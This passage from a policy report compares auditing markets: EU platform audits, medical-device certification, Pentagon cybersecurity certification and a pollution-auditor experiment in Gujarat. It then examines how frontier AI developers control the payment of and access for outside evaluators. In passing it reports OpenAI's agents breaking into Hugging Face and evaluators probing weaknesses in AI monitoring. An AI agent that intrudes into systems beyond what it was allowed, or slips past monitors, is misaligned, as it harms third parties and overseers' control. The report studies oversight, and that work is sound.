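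Large accounting firms won some of the most prominent contracts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which analyses reports from the first round, says EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also lists EY audits of Apple's App Store, Snapchat, five Google services and Pinterest. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that the Act and Britain's Online Safety Act lay the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry. Firms that already had an audit business were well placed to benefit, at least at first.

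These firms started before the rules were complete. YouTube's first audit covered the period from 28 August 2023, but the Commission didn't adopt its detailed rules for the audits until October. An accounting firm can cope with such uncertainty more easily than a start-up, because it has other work for its staff.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish what they pay their auditors, so specialist firms have a harder time judging whether the market is worth entering. The public also can't tell whether an auditor charged enough to examine a recommendation algorithm or only enough to read the company's policies.

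An auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, she must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them, according to the text of the Act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). If she can't reach an opinion on some point, she must explain why. This rule is useful where methods are immature, because it lets an auditor admit that she couldn't test something instead of approving it. But an opinion can be missing because the platform withheld data, no good test exists, or the auditor lacked the skills, so the number of missing opinions is weak evidence of how well a platform behaves.

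A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has a month to report how it will respond. A negative opinion doesn't automatically lead to a fine, and the Commission can act before an auditor has given an opinion. It opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and TikTok in February 2024, before the first audit reports came out. The Commission has its own investigators and can demand information, so it depends less on the auditors than New York's agency does. This also makes it difficult to tell how much the audits have added to enforcement.

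Auditors became available quickly, but they may not have been able to do the hardest parts of the job. Checking whether a platform has a complaints procedure is ordinary compliance work. Measuring how much illegal material its algorithm recommends is harder, because it requires a representative sample of posts and people who can judge whether each one is legal. *Doing Audits Right?* focuses on this sampling and legal analysis.

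### Europe delayed its medical-device rules

Manufacturers generally need a certificate from a notified body, a certifier they choose and pay, before selling any medical device above the lowest risk class in the EU. In 2017 the EU tightened the rules after scandals over faulty devices. Manufacturers had to provide more clinical evidence, and certifiers had to apply for approval again under stricter requirements.

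The amount of work therefore grew as the number of certifiers allowed to do it fell. According to Medtech Insight's *New German Notified Body Designated Under EU's MDR*, there were 50 certifiers under the old rules when there were only 26 under the new regulation. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, an association of certifiers, gives 18 under the new rules in 2020 and 42 in 2023. The number reached 50 in 2024, seven years after the regulation passed.

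Manufacturers couldn't wait that long, because certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. A heart valve that surgeons had used safely for twenty years would have had to leave the market if its manufacturer couldn't find a certifier in time. Strict enforcement could have harmed patients more than a delay would have, and certifiers were under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed, according to Medtech Insight's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing*.

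In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply for certification by May 2024 and sign a contract with a certifier by that September. This was a sensible way to relax the rule because devices stayed on sale, manufacturers couldn't simply put off the work for four more years, and certifiers had signed contracts that justified hiring.

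The queue was still long nearly two years later. By February 2025, certifiers had received 28,489 applications, issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. More than 15,000 applications had no recorded certificate or refusal, though manufacturers may have withdrawn some of them.

More certifiers would shorten the wait only partly. When an assessment covers both a product and the manufacturer's quality system, 60% of certifiers take 13 to 18 months and another 29% take 19 to 24, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. On average, the manufacturer accounts for 58% of that time, perhaps because it must collect missing evidence or answer questions. In a 15-month assessment, the certifier would account for a little over six months, so doubling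 its speed would save about three. Incomplete applications were also the most common reason for refusal, at 39%.

Certifiers seem to have reached a steady rate of work. Team-NB's members had issued 11,292 certificates by the end of 2024, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), and 17,260 a year later. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* gives a lower total of 16,453 for 2025, and 5,727 for 2023. On either set of figures, certifiers issued between 5,000 and 6,000 certificates in both 2024 and 2025, so the percentage growth slowed because the total had become larger.

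The regulation has caused problems besides delay. RAPS cites a study by EY for the Commission in which more than half of medical-device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges because the rules were so complex. The shortage of certifiers is probably only part of the reason, since requiring new clinical evidence would make some older products unprofitable even if there were no wait for certification.

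### The Pentagon suspended certification as assessors multiplied

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US Department of Defense must protect it with 110 security measures. For years the department largely relied on these companies to assess their own compliance. In 2020 it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many of them to hire an outside assessment firm. A certificate lasts three years, and contractors may be able to recover some of the cost through their government contracts.

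The department planned to phase in the requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Self-assessments became mandatory in applicable contracts on 10 November 2025. Third-party certification was due to follow a year later, with government-led checks for the most sensitive work in 2027 and full implementation in 2028. The schedule gave assessment firms a date to prepare for, and the number of people qualified to do the work grew quickly.

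| Date | Certified assessors | Assessment firms | Third-party certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 314 | | |
| July 2025 | 455 | | 269 |
| January 2026 | | 88 | |
| February 2026 | | | 932, including 36 conditional |
| April 2026 | | 103 | About 1,100 |
| August 2026 | Over 1,100 | Over 110 | About 2,000 |

The 2025 figures come from ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), and the January 2026 figure comes from CyberSheath (2026), which helps contractors comply. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* and PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* (2026) report the next two sets. The August figures come from Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). Cyber AB is the non-profit that accredits the assessment firms, so it has an interest in showing that the programme works.

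*Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 80,000 companies were expected to need third-party certification, while CyberSheath estimates 118,000. Each assessment requires at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors could form about 366 teams. If every team completed two assessments a month, they could certify roughly 26,000 companies in three years, about a third of the lower estimate. Cyber AB expected there to be enough capacity by the end of 2028, which would have required much more growth.

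Some of the limits on supply came from government requirements. Assessors need a background investigation that takes several months. Federal rules (eCFR) also require their firms to pass a government-run security assessment. Cyber AB wants to replace the investigations with commercial background checks and cut the minimum team from three assessors to two. The smaller minimum alone would allow 50% more teams with the same number of assessors.

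Looser, faster approval of assessment firms would have added capacity, but contractors and the Department of Defense (DoD) would have had less reason to trust the certificates. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reviewed 11 firms and found that officials had not effectively implemented the process for authorising them. Officials had ensured that the firms met 10 of the 12 requirements, but not the other two.

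There is also some evidence that contractors weren't yet using all the existing capacity. In February 2026, 110 assessments were in progress, only about one per assessment firm. Many contractors were probably still preparing, or waiting until the requirement took effect. Warnings of an immediate shortage often came from companies that sold help with compliance and so benefited from urgency.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the third-party phase, four months before it was due to begin. It said compliance costs and administrative burdens were driving innovative companies out of defence work, and did not blame a shortage of assessors. The US Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small company about $593,800, according to Troutman (2026). MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person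 company told a congressional hearing in November he had received a quote of just under $200,000. That price covered preparation and any repairs as well as the assessment, so cheaper assessors would have reduced only part of the bill.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In September it told contracting officers to remove third-party requirements from contracts. Its task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in place as of the November hearing.

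The security measures remain compulsory. The department now relies on self-assessments and some government-led checks, and companies that misreport their security can still face prosecution for false claims. In November 2026, two related contractors agreed to pay $13 million to settle such allegations, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The alleged failures began in 2018. Penalties of this size may make companies more careful, but they can come many years after an audit would have found the problem.

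Some private demand has survived. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, 78.2% of contractors said they had a third-party certificate or were still working towards one, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Large contractors can demand certificates from their suppliers whatever the government does, and only 23.3% of those in the survey said they were relaxing this requirement. Redspin has an interest in the result, and contractors who answer a survey on certification may care more about it than most contractors do. Cyber AB warns that assessment firms, which already waited through a three-year pause while the government wrote the rules, would not survive another long break.

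### What made the supply grow

Auditors invested when they knew when a requirement would take effect and which clients would have to buy. Medical-device certifiers knew both, because manufacturers could not keep selling without a certificate. Auditors of large platforms had a short list of rich clients that had to be audited every year. American assessment firms had a schedule, and their workforce more than tripled in 18 months. New York set a date, but nobody knew which employers the law covered, so a firm that hired ten bias auditors in 2023 could easily have had no work for them.

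The approval process for auditors also affects how quickly supply can grow. Europe's medical-device certifiers and America's cybersecurity assessors had to pass demanding checks before they could start work, and the checks took so long that clients faced a deadline before enough of them had been approved. New York had no such delay, but it also had no agreed standard for auditors' competence. A government could avoid some of this trade-off by opening applications early and setting the clients' deadline only after it has approved enough auditors to serve them all.

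Cancelling a requirement after auditors have invested in it may do lasting harm. Suppose an evaluator spends $2 million training ten people for a new mandate, and the government suspends it four months before it starts. Unless other clients appear, the evaluator loses most of the money. The next time the government announces a mandate, the evaluator will sensibly wait until the law takes effect before hiring, which will contribute to a shortage of auditors.

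### Why governments retreated, and whether they would for frontier AI

In both cases where a government retreated, enforcement would have hurt people it wanted to protect: patients who needed the medical devices, and small suppliers the Pentagon needed. Frontier developers would get less sympathy over the cost of an audit. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, whereas a $200,000 bill could easily ruin a company with five employees.

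AI developers could still object to delay by citing competition with China, much as the Pentagon said it was prioritising "speed to capability" when it suspended certification. That argument would be most persuasive if every release had to wait for an audit. But a government that delays a new AI model doesn't have to withdraw the old one, so the immediate harm to users is usually smaller than when a hospital loses a device it already relies on. An annual audit of the company is even less disruptive because it needn't hold up a release.

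Regulators would also have much less trouble than New York did in finding the companies that should buy an audit. They already know who most of the leading developers are, and can check their revenue and, with more difficulty, the computing power they used. But even with a complete list of companies, a developer could keep an internal research model out of the audit.

The platform audits are the closest comparison to frontier AI audits, since both markets have a few very rich clients that need outside scrutiny every year. The main difference is the expertise required. More than 50 training providers can teach America's cybersecurity assessors to check the same 110 security measures, but frontier AI has no similar list that a new auditor could learn. Money can attract accounting firms within months, as it did for the platforms, but biosecurity testers take much longer to gain experience.

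The small number of AI developers makes the shortage easier to manage than it was for medical devices. A regulator overseeing ten developers could ask each one to sign a contract with an auditor a year before its first report was due. If three of them had booked the same biosecurity team for the same month, the regulator would find out in time to move the dates. With thousands of medical device manufacturers, Europe could do little except extend the deadline for everyone.

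## Does a developer's control of payment and access weaken the audit?

Developer control probably does weaken the audit, and control of access may do as much harm as control of payment. The best evidence comes from India, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited reported false results on a large scale. False reports fell sharply when a new system took both powers from the factories and added rechecks. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI auditors, but several evaluators agreed in 2026 to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on very different terms.

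### How a finding gets softer

The argument against letting a developer hire its own auditor is that the auditor will report milder findings than the evidence supports. The auditor hopes to be hired again and knows that a severe finding makes the developer more likely to choose someone else.

An auditor who depends on the developer for payment and access can favor it without lying. If a model's safeguards fail in 4 attempts out of 100, she can truthfully write either that a persistent user will get past them or that they blocked 96% of attacks. She can also accept a weak explanation for a missing test log, or finish on schedule instead of asking for another week. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because they can't easily tell a careful audit from a lazy one.

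The third step is the most doubtful, because some developers want to know about faults and dropping an auditor after a harsh public report looks bad. METR's record gives some support to this doubt. METR published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring software in March 2026, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. METR also lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Its August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI, but the company still signed a new agreement with METR three months later.

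But both companies were under heavy public pressure by then, and METR is the best-known evaluator. A developer could drop a little-known firm without anyone asking why. Published reports also can't show how often an evaluator toned down its findings.

### Why a flat fee doesn't solve it

The Illinois audit law and the proposed FRONTIER Act both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but this does not remove the auditor's hope of future work.

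Suppose an auditor makes $150,000 profit on a $1 million audit and expects to make the same in each of the next five years if she keeps the client. A harsh report raises the chance of losing the client immediately from 10% to 50%. It therefore costs her 40% of $750,000, or $300,000, in expected profit, which is twice her profit on this audit. The flat fee guarantees her this year's $150,000 whatever she finds, but it doesn't protect her profit from future audits.

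A five-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would help much more, at least until the last year. So would having someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

### Free work still depends on access

An unpaid evaluator can still lose access to unreleased models. If it does, donors who support it because it sees inside the leading companies may lose interest. The argument about auditors who want to be paid again therefore also applies to unpaid evaluators who want to keep their access.

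A developer has less influence over an evaluator it doesn't pay. Donors keep paying the evaluator's staff for a while whatever the developer does, so the evaluator can turn down bad terms and still make payroll. It can also study models that are already public.

A developer can weaken an investigation without refusing access outright, simply by giving the evaluators too little time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at first had two days on OpenAI's premises, and six in total after two more invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers acknowledged that they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

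Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, so the developer is the first to interpret it.

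### What happened in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, much as a frontier developer does now. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of 473 plants, picked at random, used the new system while the rest carried on as before.

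The new system made several changes at once:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to pay for proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent teams went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the rechecking teams.

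The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when in fact 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. They had the same training and equipment in both places, so incentives explain the difference much better than competence does.

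Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This result matters more than the improvement in honesty, because a regulator wants accurate reports as a means of reducing pollution.

The experiment can't show how much the change in payment contributed. Perhaps the rechecks produced nearly all of the effect, because an auditor who expects a second team to test the same chimney has a good reason to report the true reading. In that case, a government could let developers keep paying their auditors and spend its money on repeating tests. If random assignment produced most of the effect, rechecks alone would achieve much less.

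Some findings of an AI audit are also harder to check than a soot measurement. A second team can remeasure a chimney's soot or rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, but it can't remeasure whether a manager ignored a warning. The Gujarat experiment also provides little evidence about access, and a frontier developer has far more ways than a factory to limit what its auditor sees. I expect a Gujarat-style reform would make AI auditors report what they see more honestly, but would have much less effect on how much developers show them.

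### Would competing auditors be lenient?

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl thinks competition will make the problem worse, and his main example is credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate the safety of each package. If an agency hesitated to give a package the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more obliging competitor.

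The rating agencies had government certification, as independent verification organizations (IVOs) would. Scholl says certification made little difference because the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade late and never threatened an agency's survival, while an agency that turned business away lost market share immediately. He expects IVOs to behave the same way, meeting the government's minimum rules and competing on speed and price.

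Customers may not push for stricter audits. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes because she could be inside during a fire. Scholl argues that some buyers of AI would take light checks as a sign that a developer concentrates on features, since much of the risk falls on people other than the buyer.

Supporters of IVOs, such as Fathom, argue that licensing would address this problem. An IVO whose clients fell short of the safety outcomes set by the government could lose its licence, and therefore all its clients. Supporters also expect IVOs to protect their own reputations. Fathom's Andrew Freedman hopes that leaving the testing to IVOs will "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them.

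The threat of revocation deters leniency only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose an IVO has four clients that each pay $4 million a year, and a strict report would certainly lose it one of them. Being strict would cost it $4 million a year and losing its licence would cost $16 million, so it would do better by being strict only if leniency carried more than a 25% chance of revocation. If a strict report had only an even chance of losing the client, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. A regulator that repeats some of the IVO's tests could plausibly create a risk that high, but one that waits for a disaster before acting probably couldn't.

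The regulator also has to be willing to use the power. Scholl points out that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and there may be even fewer IVOs. Reputation has a mixed record as a check on auditors. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had audited, but the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. A verifier can also have a different reputation with the public than with the developers who hire it.

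Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in which the private regulator could itself impose meaningful penalties on a developer. This would give the regulator an option between approving a client and dropping it. Scholl notes that Fathom's proposal leaves out this power.

Scholl's objection is strongest where developers can opt out, because a developer that dislikes a strict verifier can choose to have none. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which wouldn't let the largest developers opt out. Scholl accepts that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but says it would also end the competition that is supposed to improve the IVOs' methods.

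### What evaluators agreed to in 2026

Until this autumn, outside evaluators worked mainly under confidentiality agreements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main conclusions remained.

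In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

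The agreements that followed differ a great deal.

| Arrangement | Pay | Access | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | METR's own funds | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, July–August | METR takes no developer money | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact; evaluators couldn't independently disclose it |
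| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Paid | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Two reports | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Paid | Internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Unpaid; may accept credits | Records and saved versions from one large training run | Findings | Confidential material |
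| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Unpaid; may accept credits | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Findings | Confidential material |

#### METR at Anthropic

METR has the best terms. Its six employees have Anthropic's hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto what they write about the company's risks, incidents and practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

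The embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak its designs, though it says it will generally share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer colleagues can check the team's reasoning.

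METR is on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. SecureBio, which is on the lowest tier and needs permission to publish, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish.

A company can reasonably start a new evaluator on limited terms while it learns whether the evaluator can keep secrets. But SecureBio now has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to relax those terms, which can discourage a harsh review even without payment.

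#### OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks from 21 July. CNA reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site and that the devices they used "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

The evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. This is worse than an ordinary redaction, because readers who don't know that something is missing can't allow for it. OpenAI told Reuters in October that its standard practice lets evaluators reveal whether it made major redactions, so the pilot seems to have been stricter than usual. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

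#### OpenAI's four agreements in November

OpenAI's November agreements were better in this respect. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and outsiders would then have to take Apollo's word for it.

Apollo faces an extra restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule guards against mistakes and gossip, but it gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that is hardest to get from documents.

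Apollo can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to speak to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

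METR can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The terms of a second METR assessment, on whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour, were still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

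Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. ITPro reports that Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may well make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run shouldn't later certify it. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

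A committee overseeing safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board will have access to full reports and can speak to the evaluators directly. This is a useful safeguard because it makes it harder for executives to hide a bad result from the board. No outside regulator gets the same right under the announced terms.

Critics compare the November terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The terms fall short of that promise, but they improve on those in June, when OpenAI's communications staff had to approve METR's summary.

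Payment doesn't predict which evaluator has more freedom. METR worked under tighter publication rules in OpenAI's unpaid pilot than Apollo has in its paid one, and METR's unpaid work at Anthropic has the loosest rules of all. With only two developers, this is weak evidence about the effect of fees, but it does show that banning payment wouldn't by itself determine what an evaluator can see or publish.

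Some of the companies' concerns about secrets are reasonable, but the remedies can make auditing harder. Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having staff observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Engineers may be less candid with a colleague watching, and the second restriction would limit scarce specialists to one company at a time, even if their employer has several clients.

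### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

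Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said they did so more than once, that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that their public letter omitted a "significant breach of trust." It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment.

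OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't determine who is right. A company may have legal reasons for withholding them, and it is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But OpenAI may also have used a minor breach as a pretext. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz leans towards the researchers' account because of earlier disputes at the company, but concedes that the public explanation fits anything from a pretext to a serious offence.

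The dismissals could weaken audits even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An evaluator depends on employees to tell it which records to ask for. Employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR, and who don't know exactly what those colleagues did, may say as little as possible. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

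They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. It didn't, and in November it announced METR as one of four assessors. Apollo's agreement lists approved employees, which gives staff a clearer rule, though probably a more restrictive one than the researchers had in mind.

### What conflict-of-interest rules can fix

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations.

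A shared standard such as AEF-1 mainly helps evaluators bargain. If a developer offers three days of access and demands a veto over publication, an evaluator working alone has to accept or risk losing the job to a competitor. When competitors follow the same minimum conditions, the developer can't get better terms by switching evaluators. Readers can also compare an agreement with the standard. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer can still choose an evaluator that doesn't follow it, or the most agreeable one that does.

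METR refuses payment from developers, so it has no fee to lose if it writes a harsh report. It could still lose its free tokens and its access, and its staff may want to work for a developer one day.

Apollo Research takes fees, so it relies on narrower rules. Staff with a financial interest must recuse themselves, which is easy to check against a list of shareholdings. Apollo also refuses work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. That rule depends on Apollo's judgement about its own customer, and people who gradually soften their language may never see it as misrepresentation.

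According to Clubic, Anthropic says its evaluators should have no stake in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because its embedded team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers and with access the company grants.

All these rules apply to the evaluator, but the remaining pressure comes from the developer's powers. METR can refuse Anthropic's money, but Anthropic still decides whether to use METR as an evaluator and for how long.

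## What other ways of paying could keep auditors independent?

A compulsory levy that a regulator spends would probably make auditors most independent of developers, because developers would control neither the payment nor the choice of auditor. Most other designs change who pays but leave developers some influence over which auditor is chosen. There is little evidence about how any of these designs would perform in AI, so Brundage and colleagues recommend none of the alternatives they list, though they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention.

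| Design | Path of the money | Who selects the auditor | Who sets the scope | Who can cut the budget | New risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Developers to fund to auditor | The fund | The fund | Developers that contribute | Leniency towards the whole industry |
| Compulsory levy | Developers to regulator to auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The legislature | Lobbying over the levy and the regulator's leadership |
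| Insurance | Developers' premiums to insurer to auditor | The insurer | The insurer, guided by what the policy covers | The insurer, or a developer that drops its cover | Neglect of harms that nobody insures |
| Government purchase | Taxpayers to agency to auditor | The agency | The agency | The legislature or the executive | Political favours and grudges |
| Philanthropy | Donors to evaluator | The developer decides whom to admit | Evaluator and developer negotiate | Donors | Donors' interests narrow the questions |

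None of these designs automatically gives an auditor the right to see unreleased models. A law or a contract has to do that separately.

### A common fund for assessments

In 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They drew inspiration from TÜV, the German inspection organisation. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV.

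Each developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. Koivula and Tlaie put this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for top companies, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fees of large American companies in the S&P 500. Contributions would rise automatically as developers built more data centres. But a developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, so its contribution would need to be based on rent as well.

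The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. Keeping the fund independent of its contributors would also reduce the antitrust risk that competitors can face when they pool money.

Assessors would need a record of red-teaming and good security, and would have to use methods from an approved list. After a set period they would rotate to a different developer. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions, though Koivula and Tlaie don't specify who would impose them. The strongest penalty a voluntary fund could impose is expulsion, and an expelled developer would save money because it would no longer contribute to the fund.

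The fund would still weaken the link between a harsh report and the auditor's income. Suppose five developers each contribute $20 million a year and one leaves after a harsh report. The fund's budget falls from $100 million to $80 million, but it can spread the cut over all its auditors. Under a direct contract, the auditor who wrote the report would lose that developer's entire fee.

A fund run by an industry body would be much less independent of the industry as a whole. If auditors found that none of the five developers could reliably detect a misbehaving agent, all five might want the fund to require less strict audits. Developers do have some reason to want strict audits of each other, since one company's accident could lead to regulation of them all. The fund would still be more independent if members made five-year commitments they couldn't cancel and people from outside the industry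 held most of its board seats.

### The AI Safety Fund's record

The fund that Koivula and Tlaie wanted to expand began in October 2023, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and several philanthropic donors pledged an initial $10 million. The Meridian Institute was to hand out the money on the advice of a committee that included outside experts, grant specialists and AI company representatives, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*.

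Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund lost its outside administrator in less than two years. This could happen without any pressure from developers because no second independent body was ready to take over. An assessment fund should name an independent backup administrator in its founding rules.

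The AI Safety Fund is also very small. Spending all $10 million in two years would have come to $5 million a year, half of what Koivula and Tlaie would ask of the lowest-spending top company. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will use the remaining money for narrow research projects. Because it funds research rather than company audits, its record can't show whether developers would keep contributing after it paid for a damaging report about one of them.

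### What a levy of 0.1% would buy

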